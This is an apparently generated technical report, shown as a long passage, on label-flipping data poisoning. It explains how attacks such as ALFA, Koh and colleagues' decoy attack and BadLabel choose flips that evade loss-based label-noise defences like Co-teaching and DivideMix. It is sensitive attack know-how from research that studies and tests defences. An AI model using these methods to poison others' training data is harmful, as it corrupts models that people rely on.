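# Label-flipping attacks that defeat loss-based defences against label noise

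## How defences use training loss to find wrong labels

A label-flipping attack is a form of data poisoning that changes some of the labels in a training set and leaves the inputs untouched. The victim model is then trained on genuine photographs or sentences, some with false labels. One natural defence is label-noise learning, a group of training methods meant to produce an accurate model even when some labels are wrong. Researchers designed most of these methods for accidental errors. Many treat a label as suspect when its training loss is high, meaning that the model fits it badly. An attacker who knows this can look for false labels that the model will fit well.

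### Training loss and the sources of wrong labels

A classifier learns from pairs of an input and a label. For each input the model outputs a probability for every class, and training adjusts the model's parameters, a small batch of examples at a time, so that the assigned labels become more probable. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. The usual measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss, which for an example with a single assigned label comes down to

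ℓ = −log(probability that the model gives to the assigned label).

The per-sample loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the assigned label. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; at 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. The true class does not enter the formula, so a model that recognises the dog in a picture labelled "cat" has a high loss on that picture. The defences described below depend on this.

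Large datasets contain wrong labels mostly because careful labelling is expensive. *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) lists cheaper substitutes: search-engine queries, social media tags, labels generated by software, and a single annotator for each example. *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (Li and Zhu, 2024), a survey, gives an estimated error rate of 38.5% for Clothing1M, a set of a million pictures from shopping websites, each labelled from a keyword in the surrounding text. The estimate is about 8% for ANIMAL-10N, which fifteen recruited students labelled after an hour of training, even though it consists of pairs of animals that people easily confuse. The noise rate, written ρ, is the fraction of training labels that are wrong.

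Since nobody knows exactly which labels in such collections are wrong, researchers usually test their methods by adding wrong labels to a clean benchmark. They often use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures in ten classes. Under symmetric noise, a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes, so a mislabelled dog is as likely to be labelled a ship as a cat. Conventions differ, and Li and colleagues draw the replacement from all ten classes, including the true one, so a nominal 50% noise rate on CIFAR-10 leaves about 45% of the labels wrong. Under asymmetric noise, the wrong label depends on the true class and is usually a similar one, so some deer are labelled as horses. Instance-dependent noise also depends on the individual input. For example, a blurred photograph of a cat whose ears look tufted is labelled "lynx", while a sharp one keeps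 its correct label. Such errors are usually most frequent near the boundary between two classes.

Unlike these processes, an attacker has an aim, and chooses which examples to relabel and what labels to give them. The aim may be to lower the victim model's accuracy or to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input carries a trigger the attacker has chosen. An attacker can create a backdoor by changing labels alone. In this report, a flipped label is one that an attacker has changed, and a wrong label is one that is false for any other reason. The distinction matters because the evidence for loss-based defences comes almost entirely from wrong labels, mostly random ones.

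### Why networks fit correct labels first

Neural networks can fit any labels if they train for long enough. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one and trained standard networks on the relabelled images. A small version of the Inception image network reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 9.78% on the test set, where guessing gives 10%. On ImageNet, with a million random labels from 1,000 classes, training accuracy was still 95.20%. When they randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks again fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the randomised share. A low loss at the end of training is therefore not evidence that a label is correct.

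The order in which networks fit the labels is more informative. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Accuracy on held-out data peaked before training accuracy became high, then fell as the networks fit the remaining labels. During this second phase, the networks' decision boundaries also became much more intricate, as measured by how many data points had a slightly altered neighbour that the network put in a different class. In a further experiment, they trained a network for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points. On real data, the network classified some examples correctly almost every time and others almost never, whereas on random data the examples differed much less. Their explanation is that real data contain patterns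 shared by many examples, and that networks learn these patterns before they memorise individual cases.

This tendency to fit correct labels before memorising randomly wrong ones is called early learning. The experiments link it to shared patterns, and only indirectly to correctness. Models learn random wrong labels last because those labels have no pattern in common. A model could well learn wrong labels that share a pattern as early as correct ones, but neither experiment tested this.

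*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) mathematically analyses a two-layer convolutional network trained on an artificial problem with two classes, +1 and −1. Each example contains a fixed signal vector multiplied by its true class, which all members of that class share, and random noise unique to the example. Each label is then flipped with a fixed probability below one half. The network can reduce its loss by growing weights along the signal, which amounts to learning the classes, or along the noise of a single example, which amounts to memorising it.

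At each training step, leaving aside constants and inactive neurons, the weight on the signal changes in proportion to

(sum of |ℓ′| over correct labels) − (sum of |ℓ′| over wrong labels),

where |ℓ′| is the steepness of an example's loss, that is, how hard the example pushes on the weights. At the start the network's outputs are close to zero and every example pushes about equally hard, so the majority prevails. With 20% of the labels wrong, eighty examples in every hundred push the signal weight up and twenty push it down, and it grows at about 60% of the speed it would have with clean labels. The weight on an example's private noise has only that one example behind it.

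For a correctly labelled example the signal and the memorised noise both support the assigned label. For a wrongly labelled one they oppose each other. The network's score in favour of the assigned label is then roughly

- signal + memorised noise, if the label is correct;
- memorised noise − signal, if the label is wrong.

As long as the signal term is larger than the noise term, examples with correct labels have positive scores and those with wrong labels have negative scores. The proof uses the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), which is the two-class form of cross-entropy and equals log 2, about 0.69, at a score of zero. At some point in training, therefore, every correct label has a loss of at most log 2 and every wrong label has a loss of at least log 2, so a single threshold separates them. In the second stage, the correct examples are already well fitted and have less and less effect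 on the weight updates. The wrong ones continue to affect the updates until the network has memorised the noise of at least a constant fraction of them and its test error has risen. Han, Huang and colleagues saw the same two stages when they trained a standard image network on two CIFAR-10 classes with 20% of the labels reversed. Accuracy on the wrong labels first dropped and later climbed to 100%.

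The result is strong but applies to a narrow case. The proof assumes that label errors occur at random, independently of the noise specific to each example, that inputs are very high-dimensional, and that signal strength and sample size are in a particular balance. The paper leaves structured and adversarial label noise to future work. The assumption of random errors need not hold when an attacker picks examples by their appearance.

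There is some evidence that models also learn true labels before wrong ones when the labelling mistakes are human. Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, used a version of CIFAR-10 that paid online workers had relabelled, with about 40% of the labels wrong. They measured how closely each training step agreed with the direction that would raise the model's confidence in a given class. Early in training, the agreement was greatest for the true class, even on mislabelled pictures, and the assigned class overtook it only later. Their argument requires each example to be more likely to carry its true label than any other single label. They also found that some correctly labelled pictures are hard to learn and have losses as high as those of mislabelled ones, so a strict loss threshold discards good data and a lenient one lets errors in.

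### Co-teaching

Defences based on early learning make the small-loss assumption, which is that examples with low loss early in training are correctly labelled. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) turned this assumption into a simple algorithm that later work has often built on. The algorithm trains two networks of the same design from different random starting points, and for each batch it does the following.

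1. Both networks compute the loss of every example in the batch.
2. Each network's lowest-loss examples, up to a set fraction of the batch, form its selection.
3. The first network trains on the second network's selection, and the second on the first's. The rest of the batch goes unused in that step.

The fraction kept in epoch T is

R(T) = 1 − τ · min(T/10, 1),

where τ is the final share to discard. Han and colleagues set it equal to the noise rate ρ, which they assume the trainer knows or can estimate. Suppose that ρ is 0.45 and a batch holds 128 examples. In the fifth epoch each network selects about 99 of them, and from the tenth epoch onwards about 70. The schedule starts generously because the networks have not yet memorised anything, and tightens before they begin to.

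If a single network selects its own training examples, a wrong label it accepts once is more likely to be accepted again, because training on the label lowers its loss. Two networks with different starting weights make partly different mistakes, so having each select examples for the other keeps a mistake from feeding straight back into the network that made it. This helps only to the extent that the mistakes differ. If something in the data gives a wrong label a low loss in both networks, each will pass it to the other.

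Co-teaching worked well on random errors. In the hardest CIFAR-10 test, 45% of each class's labels were changed to one particular other class, so the true class led by only ten percentage points. Ordinary training reached a test accuracy of 49.50% in this test, and Co-teaching reached 72.62%. With 50% symmetric noise, they reached 48.87% and 74.02%. F-correction, which first estimates how often each class gets mistaken for each other class and then adjusts the loss, did slightly better than Co-teaching at 20% symmetric noise (84.55% against 82.32%) but reached only 6.61% in the hardest test. Failures like this are part of why selecting by loss is appealing, since it needs no estimate of which classes get confused.

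The method needs a good value for the share of each batch to discard, and the true noise rate is not always the best choice. On MNIST, with the same 45% noise, Han and colleagues got 87.63% accuracy when they discarded 45% of each batch, 97.89% when they discarded 56.25%, and 69.47% when they discarded 67.5%.

### DivideMix

DivideMix, by Li and colleagues, replaces the fixed share with a statistical model of the losses. It also uses the suspect examples, because their inputs are still good even if their labels are wrong. It too trains two networks. After a warm-up of ordinary training on all the data (10 epochs for CIFAR-10, 30 for the hundred-class CIFAR-100), it repeats the same cycle every epoch.

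It first computes the loss of every training example under one network and fits a two-component Gaussian mixture to these values. The assumption is that the losses come from two overlapping bell curves, a low one for correct labels and a high one for wrong labels. The fitting procedure, expectation-maximisation, alternates between assigning examples to the curves in proportion to how well they fit and re-estimating the curves from those assignments. Each curve ends up with a weight π, a mean m and a standard deviation s. For an example with loss ℓ, the probability that its label is correct is then the posterior probability of the low-loss curve:

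w(ℓ) = π₁N(ℓ; m₁, s₁) / [π₁N(ℓ; m₁, s₁) + π₂N(ℓ; m₂, s₂)],

where N is the height of the bell curve at ℓ and the subscript 1 marks the curve with the smaller mean.

In one example, the low-loss Gaussian has a weight of 0.6, a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the high-loss Gaussian has a weight of 0.4, a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.15. At a loss of 0.2, their heights are about 1.08 and 0.076. Multiplying by the weights gives 0.648 and 0.030, so the posterior probability of the low-loss component is 0.648/0.678, or about 0.96, which suggests that the label is correct. The posterior falls to one half at a loss of roughly 0.25 and to about 0.01 at a loss of 0.3.

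If the two curves coincide, their heights cancel out of the formula, so w equals π₁ and every example has a posterior of 0.6 whatever its loss. With a cut-off of 0.5, the procedure would accept every label in the dataset, or reject every label if π₁ were 0.4. The result can be even worse if flipped labels have lower losses than correct ones. The mixture may then separate the two groups well but identify the flipped labels as correct, because the calculation doesn't check which labels are in the low-loss group. BadLabel, an attack published some years after DivideMix, flips labels so that their losses are hard to distinguish from those of correct labels.

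Examples with w of at least 0.5 (0.6 in the tests with 90% noise) go into a labelled set, and the others lose their labels and go into an unlabelled set. As in Co-teaching, the division that comes from one network serves to train the other. An accepted label does not survive entirely intact. DivideMix replaces it with the blend

w × assigned label + (1 − w) × the network's own prediction,

so a label with w = 0.96 is almost unchanged, while one that only just passes is nearly half prediction. For an unlabelled example, the average prediction of both networks over several altered copies of the picture serves as the target. The procedure sharpens both kinds of target towards their most probable class. It then trains on weighted averages of pairs of pictures and of their targets, a technique from semi-supervised learning, the branch of machine learning that combines labelled with unlabelled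 data.

A successful flip can therefore do harm in two ways. If a flipped label has a low loss, the defence adds it to the labelled set with nearly full weight. If a correct label has a high loss, the defence replaces it with a guess from networks that have been learning from the flipped labels.

Li and colleagues encountered a mild form of this problem without an attacker. With 40% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, the network overfitted the wrong labels during the warm-up. Most losses ended up near zero, so the mixture model could no longer separate correct labels from wrong ones. They added a penalty on confident predictions during the warm-up, which spread the losses out again and worked for errors such as deer labelled as horses. But the overfitting fits the account of early learning given above, since these errors follow a regular rule and the network learned them within ten epochs.

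### Selection by loss in recent work

Selection by loss is still the standard approach in research on wrong labels. Pan and colleagues (2025) describe a general consensus that it is effective. They offer their own method as an addition to existing selectors; it tracks whether confidence in the assigned label rises faster than confidence in the other classes. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency*, call the criterion widely adopted and count Co-teaching and DivideMix among its main examples. Both papers are describing the research literature, and neither has figures on how many companies filter their training data this way.

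Sun and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's prediction and the label instead of the cross-entropy loss. When the label is a single class, this divergence depends only on the probability that the model gives to that class and falls as that probability rises, so it ranks examples in the same order as the cross-entropy loss. A flipped label with a low loss therefore also has a low divergence. Their method also uses each example's nearest neighbours, which provide information that the example's own loss lacks.

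Some recent methods rely even less on the loss. *SelectMix* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) splits the training data into parts, predicts each part's labels with a model trained on the others, and marks an example as suspect when the prediction and the assigned label disagree. Because the model has not trained on the labels it is used to check, a label cannot lower its own loss by being memorised. However, the model has still trained on any flipped labels in the other parts.

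## Early attacks on linear classifiers, and one planned around a loss filter

Much of the early research on label-flipping attacks concerned linear classifiers, which are simple enough for an attacker to work out in advance how the model will react to a change in its training data. A linear classifier with two classes, +1 and −1, computes a score f(x) = w·x + b, a weighted sum of the input's features plus a constant, and the sign of the score decides the class. The usual target was the support vector machine, or SVM, which measures misfit with the hinge loss,

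max(0, 1 − y·f(x)),

where y is the assigned label. The loss is zero when the score has the right sign and a size of at least 1, and otherwise it grows in proportion to the shortfall. An email with the label +1 and a score of 3 has a loss of 0. If an attacker flips its label to −1 and the model stays the same, the loss jumps to 4, and a filter on the loss would catch the flip easily. But the victim trains on the flipped labels, so the model changes too, and the attacker has to plan for the model that comes out at the end.

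### The attacker's problem and why exact search fails

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, wrote this task as one optimisation problem with another inside it. Let zᵢ be 1 if the attacker flips the label of training example i and 0 otherwise, so that the label in the poisoned set is y′ᵢ = yᵢ(1 − 2zᵢ). The attacker chooses the zᵢ to

maximise Σ loss(y, f′(x)) over a set of test examples,

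where f′ is the classifier f that minimises γ Σ loss(y′ᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + ‖f‖² over the training examples,

and Σ cᵢzᵢ ≤ C.

The attacker solves the outer problem. The victim solves the inner one, fitting the poisoned labels while keeping the classifier's weights small, and γ sets the balance between these two aims. Flipping label i uses cᵢ of the attacker's total budget C. If every cᵢ is 1, as in the experiments, C is the largest number of labels the attacker may flip.

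Testing each set of flips requires retraining the model, and there are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300. Xiao and colleagues started an exhaustive search of this size on a 12-core workstation and gave up after a month. Ranking the labels by how much flipping each one would harm the current model is a poor substitute, because every flip changes the model and therefore how much harm the next flip would do.

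### Flips against support vector machines

A year earlier, *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) had approximated the problem with a heuristic search for the label flips that would most raise error on a separate validation set. The paper showed that an attacker who controls part of the training data can subvert an SVM's training, and it proposed a correction.

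The correction changes the kernel matrix, which holds a similarity score for every pair of training examples. During training, the SVM multiplies each score by the product of the two examples' labels. Biggio and colleagues assumed that labels flip at random, independently and with the same probability μ. On average, these flips multiply the product of two different examples' labels by (1 − 2μ)², which is 0.64 when μ is 0.1, but don't change the entry that pairs an example with itself. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) explains that building this into the matrix makes every example more likely to become a support vector, one of the examples that determine the boundary's position. The boundary then depends less on any one label.

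An attacker who chooses flips for their combined effect violates the assumption that labels flip independently. Xiao and colleagues adapted their attack to the corrected SVM, which withstood random flips but still performed much worse under the adapted attack.

That attack, ALFA, replaces the two-level problem with a single minimisation. The attacker looks for a poisoned training set S′ that the retrained classifier fits well and the original classifier fits badly. Apart from a term that keeps the weights small, the quantity to minimise is

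(loss on S′ of the classifier trained on S′) − (loss on S′ of the classifier trained on the original labels).

For the email with a score of 3, the flipped label has a loss of 4 under the original classifier, so the email contributes −4 if retraining reduces that loss to 0. An email with a score of 0.2 can contribute −1.2 at best. The attacker therefore prefers labels that strongly contradict the original classifier's scores, provided that one retrained model can fit them all.

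The computation starts with two copies of every example, one for each label, and gives each pair weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. It then alternates between training an SVM on the weighted copies and shifting weight, within the budget, towards the copies that lower the total most. The weights settle after five to ten rounds, and the attacker flips the labels whose false copies have the most weight. This takes about three seconds for 300 examples.

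Xiao and colleagues flipped 20 of 100 training labels in an artificial two-dimensional dataset and trained an SVM with a radial basis function kernel on it. This SVM can draw curved boundaries because it applies a linear classifier to transformed inputs. The flips raised its error from 3.2% to 32.4%, whereas 20 random flips hardly changed it.

They also measured what share of the labels an attacker must flip to raise the error to 50%, the level of a coin toss, using 200 training examples from each of ten real datasets. With the curved boundary, ALFA needed to flip between 2.2% and 22.3% of the labels, depending on the dataset, and random flipping needed between 6.6% and 41.8%. The two lowest figures come from the same dataset, so the classifier trained on it was fragile even to random label errors. With straight boundaries, ALFA needed more flips, from 17.3% to 44.2%, and on four of the ten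 datasets, simply flipping the examples furthest from the boundary took fewer. Flipping the examples nearest to the boundary, the sort of mistake a careless human labeller makes, did the least damage.

ALFA's objective favours flips that the retrained classifier fits, so a successful attack tends to leave flipped labels with low losses at the end of training. Xiao and colleagues did not test this implication for loss-based defences, and an SVM experiment cannot show whether flipped labels would also have low losses early in the training of a neural network.

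*Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2022) adds two heuristics to this line of work. The first treats the labels as continuous numbers and follows the gradient of the test error. The second builds up sets of flips whose effects on the error are correlated. The paper assumes the attacker has perfect knowledge of the training data and the victim's system, because it aims to find the greatest possible damage. The error rates in this literature are worst cases in the sense that they assume such an attacker.

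### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, used a simpler search. To choose each flip, the attacker tries every label still unchanged, retrains the model with that one extra flip, and keeps the flip that gives the highest loss on a validation set. Choosing 20 flips out of 100 this way takes 1,810 rounds of training, against about 5 × 10²⁰ for an exhaustive search. However, the attacker cannot undo an early flip that combines badly with later ones. This much retraining is also still practical only for small models, so BadLabel uses an approximation that needs less computation for deep networks.

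Paudice and colleagues tested the attack on a linear classifier with the hinge loss and 100 training examples. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the average error by 2.8 on a breast cancer dataset, by 6.0 on distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s, and by 4.5 on a spam dataset.

For each training example, their defence finds the k closest other examples by straight-line distance between features, without using the loss. If the most common label among these neighbours has at least a share η of the votes, the example takes that label. Paudice and colleagues set η to 0.5 in their main experiment. With two classes, the most common label always has at least half the votes, so in effect a majority vote decided every label in the training set.

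With this defence and 20% of the labels flipped, the error on the cancer and spam datasets was similar to the error on clean data, and on the digits it was only slightly higher. The defence slightly reduced accuracy when there was no attack, probably because the vote also overturns correct labels where the two classes overlap. Higher values of η overturned fewer labels and gave less protection. The defender also needs a small set of trusted examples, which Paudice and colleagues used to choose k.

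The defence relies on flipped labels being isolated. Flips chosen for maximum damage tend to lie deep inside the other class, where correctly labelled neighbours outvote them. An attacker who expects the vote could instead flip a whole group of neighbouring examples. If six of an example's ten nearest neighbours have flipped labels, the vote keeps the example's label if it was flipped and changes it if it was correct. Paudice and colleagues left coordinated attacks, and attackers who try to avoid detection, to future work. Their results also depend on straight-line distance being a good guide to similarity. This holds for small pictures of digits, but other kinds of data may need neighbours in a different feature space.

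### Choosing the final model first

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) studied an attacker who has to get past a filter on the loss, unlike the attackers described so far. This attacker has more power than a label-flipping attacker because he adds new points to the training set and chooses their inputs as well as their labels. He also knows the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure.

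In what Koh and colleagues call the loss defence, the defender trains a linear classifier on the whole poisoned dataset, discards the 5% of points in each class with the highest losses, and trains the final classifier on the rest. Unlike Co-teaching and DivideMix, this defence uses the losses of a fully trained model.

Planning around this filter is difficult because the points it removes depend on the model, and the model depends on the poisoned points, which the attacker has to choose in advance. If the attacker adds only points with a low loss under the current model, those points agree with the model and can hardly change it.

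Koh and colleagues broke the circle by choosing the final model first. The attack has these steps.

1. The attacker adds copies of some test examples to the clean training data, with their labels flipped, and trains a classifier on the result. This gives what Koh and colleagues call decoy parameters: a model with a high error on the test set that still fits the clean training data fairly well. The attacker makes many such models and tries them in turn.
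2. He searches for poisoned points that would pull the defender's training towards the decoy. He considers only points whose loss under the decoy is below a threshold τ.
3. He adds these points to the training set. If the pull is strong enough, the defender's model ends up close to the decoy. The poisoned points then have low losses under the defender's model too, and the filter leaves them in.

In the most damaging version, the min-max attack, the attacker repeatedly adds the point with the highest loss under the current model, among those with a loss of at most 0.25 under the decoy. The current model fits such a point badly, so the point has a strong effect on training, and the limit on its loss under the decoy means that this effect moves the model toward the decoy.

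This attack added poisoned points equal to 3% of the clean training data, and raised the error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews. For Enron, that was about 124 poisoned messages added to 4,137 clean ones. The defender discarded more points than the attacker had added, so the defence failed mainly because the filter removed mostly clean points.

A comparison on Enron shows how much the decoy contributed. When Koh and colleagues ran the attack without the limit on the loss under the decoy, the poisoned points had high losses and the loss defence held the error to 10.0%. With the limit, the error rose to 23.7%. The loss defence therefore protected much better against an attacker who ignored it than against one who had planned for it.

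The attack also had to pass four other filters, including one that discards points far from their nearest neighbours, and it did so partly by concentrating the poison in a few places. Koh and colleagues proved that, against a two-class SVM with a fixed filter of a suitable shape, an attacker never needs more than two distinct poisoned points, one per class, each repeated as needed. Points in a tight cluster are each other's nearest neighbours, so a distance filter passes them. Clustering, the linear counterpart of wrong labels that share a pattern, also helps against the loss defence, because a model that fits one point in the cluster fits them all, which reduces the training loss more than fitting a single stray point.

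The attack has limits. A related attack from the same paper changes the poisoned inputs step by step to raise the test error. It had almost no effect on telling 1s from 7s, where the classes are easy to separate and earlier work had already put an upper bound on the possible damage. The attacker must also predict the defender's model well. When the defender used the logistic loss instead of the hinge loss, or made a single pass over the data instead of training to the optimum, the loss defence became much more effective, while the other filters still failed. Koh and colleagues suggest that an attacker should leave a margin for error by aiming well below the filter's threshold. They left open whether their attacks would work on neural networks, where a different random starting point can lead to a different model.

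In an appendix, Koh and colleagues adapted ALFA to test how much damage their attacker could do with labels alone. The attacker took examples from the test set, flipped their labels and added them to the training data. With the same 3% budget on Enron, this raised the error by about 2 percentage points when the only defence was a filter on distance from each class's centre, whereas their full attacks added 15 to 20 points against stronger filters.

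The hinge loss suggests why. A badly fitted example pushes the weight vector w in the direction y·x. Flipping the label reverses the push, but its size and the line it acts along depend on the input, which an attacker can choose if he writes the input but not if he only flips labels. The 2-point rise is one result for one flipping method at a small budget, and it is compatible with the heavy damage in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, which often flipped 10% or 20% of the labels.

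### Flipped labels compared with altered gradients

More recent work gives a higher estimate of what flips can do. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, studied distributed training, in which many computers each work on a share of the data. In each round, every computer sends a server a gradient, which lists how much the loss would change with a small change to each of the model's weights. The server combines the gradients and updates the model. A participant who only flips labels can send only gradients that real inputs would produce under some choice of labels, whereas one who tampers with gradients can send any numbers.

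Their attacker sees the current model and chooses new flips in every round. He controls a fraction k of the batch and may flip a fraction b of the labels he controls, so he can cause a noise rate of ρ = kb. He tries to make each round's gradient agree as little as possible with the honest one, instead of solving the two-level problem for all of training.

For softmax regression, a linear classifier for several classes, this smaller problem has an exact solution. The honest gradient has one row g_c for each class c. Changing the label of an input x from y to c reduces the agreement in proportion to

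(g_c − g_y)·x.

The attacker finds the best replacement label for each example he controls, ranks the examples by this quantity, and flips their labels in that order until the budget runs out. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi proved that if the server averages the gradients, no other choice of flips does better on this measure in a given round. The proof does not extend to the final error, since making the best choice in each round need not be the best plan overall.

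They tested the attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using softmax regression and a small two-layer neural network. It generally reduced accuracy more than the same number of random flips, and altering 5% of the labels was enough to cause a measurable drop. For a given ρ, the attacker often did better by controlling many examples and flipping a few of them than by controlling a few and flipping most, because a larger pool contains more of the very harmful flips. The attacker's gradients were also hard to detect by size, because on average they were within 3% of the size of the honest gradients.

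The comparison with gradient tampering covers only the two-layer network, at budgets from 5% to 45%. It uses an established attack called Little is Enough, in which malicious participants shift every number in the average honest gradient by three standard deviations. The server combined the gradients by taking the median of each number, or by averaging after dropping the highest and lowest 10%. Under both rules, the damage from flipped labels came close to that from altered gradients, and random flips did less damage.

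This is a notable result for an attacker who cannot change the inputs, but the rival attack is deliberately restrained to evade these specific rules. A participant who can send any numbers could do far more damage to a server that takes a plain average. Unlike someone who poisons a dataset and then releases it, the flipping attacker can also give the same picture a different false label each time it comes up, in response to what the model has just learned.

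## How BadLabel chooses which labels to flip

Someone who releases a poisoned dataset has to choose every flip before the victim starts training, so they cannot adjust the flips as the model changes. The attacker studied by El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi had an easier job, because he saw the victim's current model in each round and could choose new flips in response. In a targeted version of that attack, each round's flips push the model towards parameters the attacker picked in advance.

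*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) calls this the training-data-only setting. The paper notes that methods for solving the two-level problem do not apply there, because they need access to the training procedure. Having more than two classes adds a further difficulty, because the attacker must also choose which false label to give each selected example. With ten classes, there are nine options. For support vector machines, the multi-class hinge loss gives a natural choice, but the paper considers the best choice unclear for non-convex models, such as neural networks.

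BadLabel is a label-flipping attack that uses a single score to choose both which examples to relabel and which false labels to give them. Zhang, Song and colleagues proposed it in *BadLabel* (2023; journal version 2024) as a hard test for label-noise learning. The attacker trains an ordinary network on the correct labels and records its scores for how plausible each class is for each example. The attacker then selects the examples with the lowest scores for any class and relabels each one as its lowest-scoring class.

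### What the attacker knows and can change

The attacker has all the training inputs and their correct labels. He changes between 20% and 80% of the labels, leaves the inputs unchanged, and has no further influence once the victim begins training. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, this means flipping between 10,000 and 40,000 labels. A contractor who labels a dataset or someone who republishes a popular one could have this much control, but a person who contributes a few thousand examples to a large collection could not.

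The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's training method, because the calculation doesn't involve any defence. He doesn't need to know the victim's architecture either. Zhang and colleagues computed the flips with a PreAct-ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, and in one experiment the victim was a DenseNet, which connects its layers differently. Their attacker knows less than the one in Paudice and colleagues' experiments, who knew the victim's learning algorithm, loss function and features. However, Zhang and colleagues allow their attacker to change many more labels.

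Results at 80% noise are less informative about the defences than results at 20% and 40%. Under symmetric noise at 80%, a ship in CIFAR-10 keeps its correct label with a probability of 20% and gets each of the nine false labels with a probability of about 9%, so "ship" is still the most common label for ships. If an attacker instead relabels 80% of the ships as frogs, "frog" becomes the most common label, and the dataset looks much like one in which "frog" means ship. No method could tell those two datasets apart from the labelled pictures alone, so a defence that fails at this rate may be failing at an impossible task.

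### The objective

Let pₜ(c | xᵢ) be the probability that the attacker's network gives to class c for input xᵢ after epoch t. The attacker chooses the new labels ỹᵢ to

maximise (1/T) Σₜ Σᵢ −log pₜ(ỹᵢ | xᵢ),

where ỹᵢ may differ from the correct label yᵢ for only a fraction ρ of the examples.

The inner sum is the total loss of the poisoned labels under one model. The outer sum averages this loss over T models, so that the choice does not depend on the peculiarities of any one model. The models are snapshots of a single network, taken once per epoch as it trains on the correct labels. The experiments used T = 120.

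In the earlier attacks on linear classifiers, every flip changed the model and with it the value of every other flip. Here, the flips do not affect the models in the formula at all. If the attacker changes the label of example i from yᵢ to c, the objective rises by

(1/T) Σₜ log [pₜ(yᵢ | xᵢ) / pₜ(c | xᵢ)],

whatever he does to the other labels. He could solve the problem exactly by finding the class with the largest gain for each example and then taking the examples with the largest gains until the budget runs out.

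On CIFAR-10, BadLabel needs one round of training and a table of 500,000 scores, one for each pairing of image and class. The greedy search that Paudice and colleagues used would take about 800 million rounds of training to choose 20,000 flips on the same dataset, even if each example had only one possible false label.

With this simplification, the objective no longer measures what the attacker wants, because it includes neither the victim's test error nor the victim's model. ALFA, Xiao and colleagues' attack on support vector machines, also selects labels with a high loss under the original classifier, but it requires the retrained classifier to fit them too. BadLabel drops that second requirement. The formula doesn't guarantee that the flips will do much harm or get past a filter on the loss, so both have to be tested by experiment.

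### From the loss to the affinity score

BadLabel reaches its flips by a gradient method, which treats the label as a list of adjustable numbers. Write the label as a vector q with one entry per class, equal to 1 for the assigned class and 0 for the others. The cross-entropy loss is then

ℓ = −Σ_c q_c log p_c,

and its derivative with respect to the entry for class c is

∂ℓ/∂q_c = −log p_c.

Adding weight to a class therefore raises the loss at a rate equal to minus the log of that class's probability. The rate is 0.02 for a class with a probability of 0.98 and 5.3 for one with a probability of 0.005. The loss rises fastest when the attacker moves weight towards the classes with the lowest predicted probabilities.

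A step of gradient ascent adds −α log p_c to each entry, where the step size α is a small constant. Zhang and colleagues start the climb from the negated true label, with −1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. If one reverses all the signs, so that low values mark the best candidates for a flip, the result is the affinity score, a running score of how plausible each class is for the example. It starts at 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class, and each epoch changes it by

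s_c ← s_c + α log p_c.

The log of a probability is never positive, so every score falls or stays the same. Scores fall quickly for improbable classes and barely change for probable ones. The algorithm then normalises the scores. The paper suggests using the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides the results by their sum, giving positive numbers that add up to 1.

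The head start for the true class matters mainly at the beginning of training, when the network's predictions are poor. With α = 0.1, another class could overtake the true class in the first epoch only if the network assigned it more than e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the true class's probability. The correct label is therefore unlikely to be ranked least plausible by accident.

### Which examples come first

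After the last epoch, the attacker ranks the examples by their lowest class score. The attacker then relabels the examples at the bottom of the ranking, up to a fraction ρ of the dataset, with their lowest-scoring classes.

One update with α = 0.1 shows what kind of example this favours. Suppose there are three classes and the true class is class 1. For a typical picture, the network gives the classes probabilities of 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005. The logs are about −0.02, −4.20 and −5.30, so the scores become

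(1 − 0.002, 0 − 0.42, 0 − 0.53) ≈ (1.00, −0.42, −0.53).

For an ambiguous picture with probabilities of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05, the same calculation gives (0.94, −0.09, −0.30). The typical picture has the lower minimum (−0.53 against −0.30), so the attacker flips it first, to class 3. In general, the attacker starts with pictures that the network classifies confidently and gives each one the label that fits it worst.

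The normalisation matters when the network is confident but mistaken. The third picture in this table also belongs to class 1, but the network classifies it as class 2. The gain is how much flipping the label to class 3 would raise the loss under this one model.

| Picture | Probabilities of classes 1, 2, 3 | Gain | Lowest score before softmax | Lowest score after softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0.98, 0.015, 0.005 | 5.28 | −0.53 | 0.149 |
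| Ambiguous | 0.55, 0.40, 0.05 | 2.40 | −0.30 | 0.176 |
| Misclassified | 0.01, 0.985, 0.005 | 0.69 | −0.53 | 0.178 |

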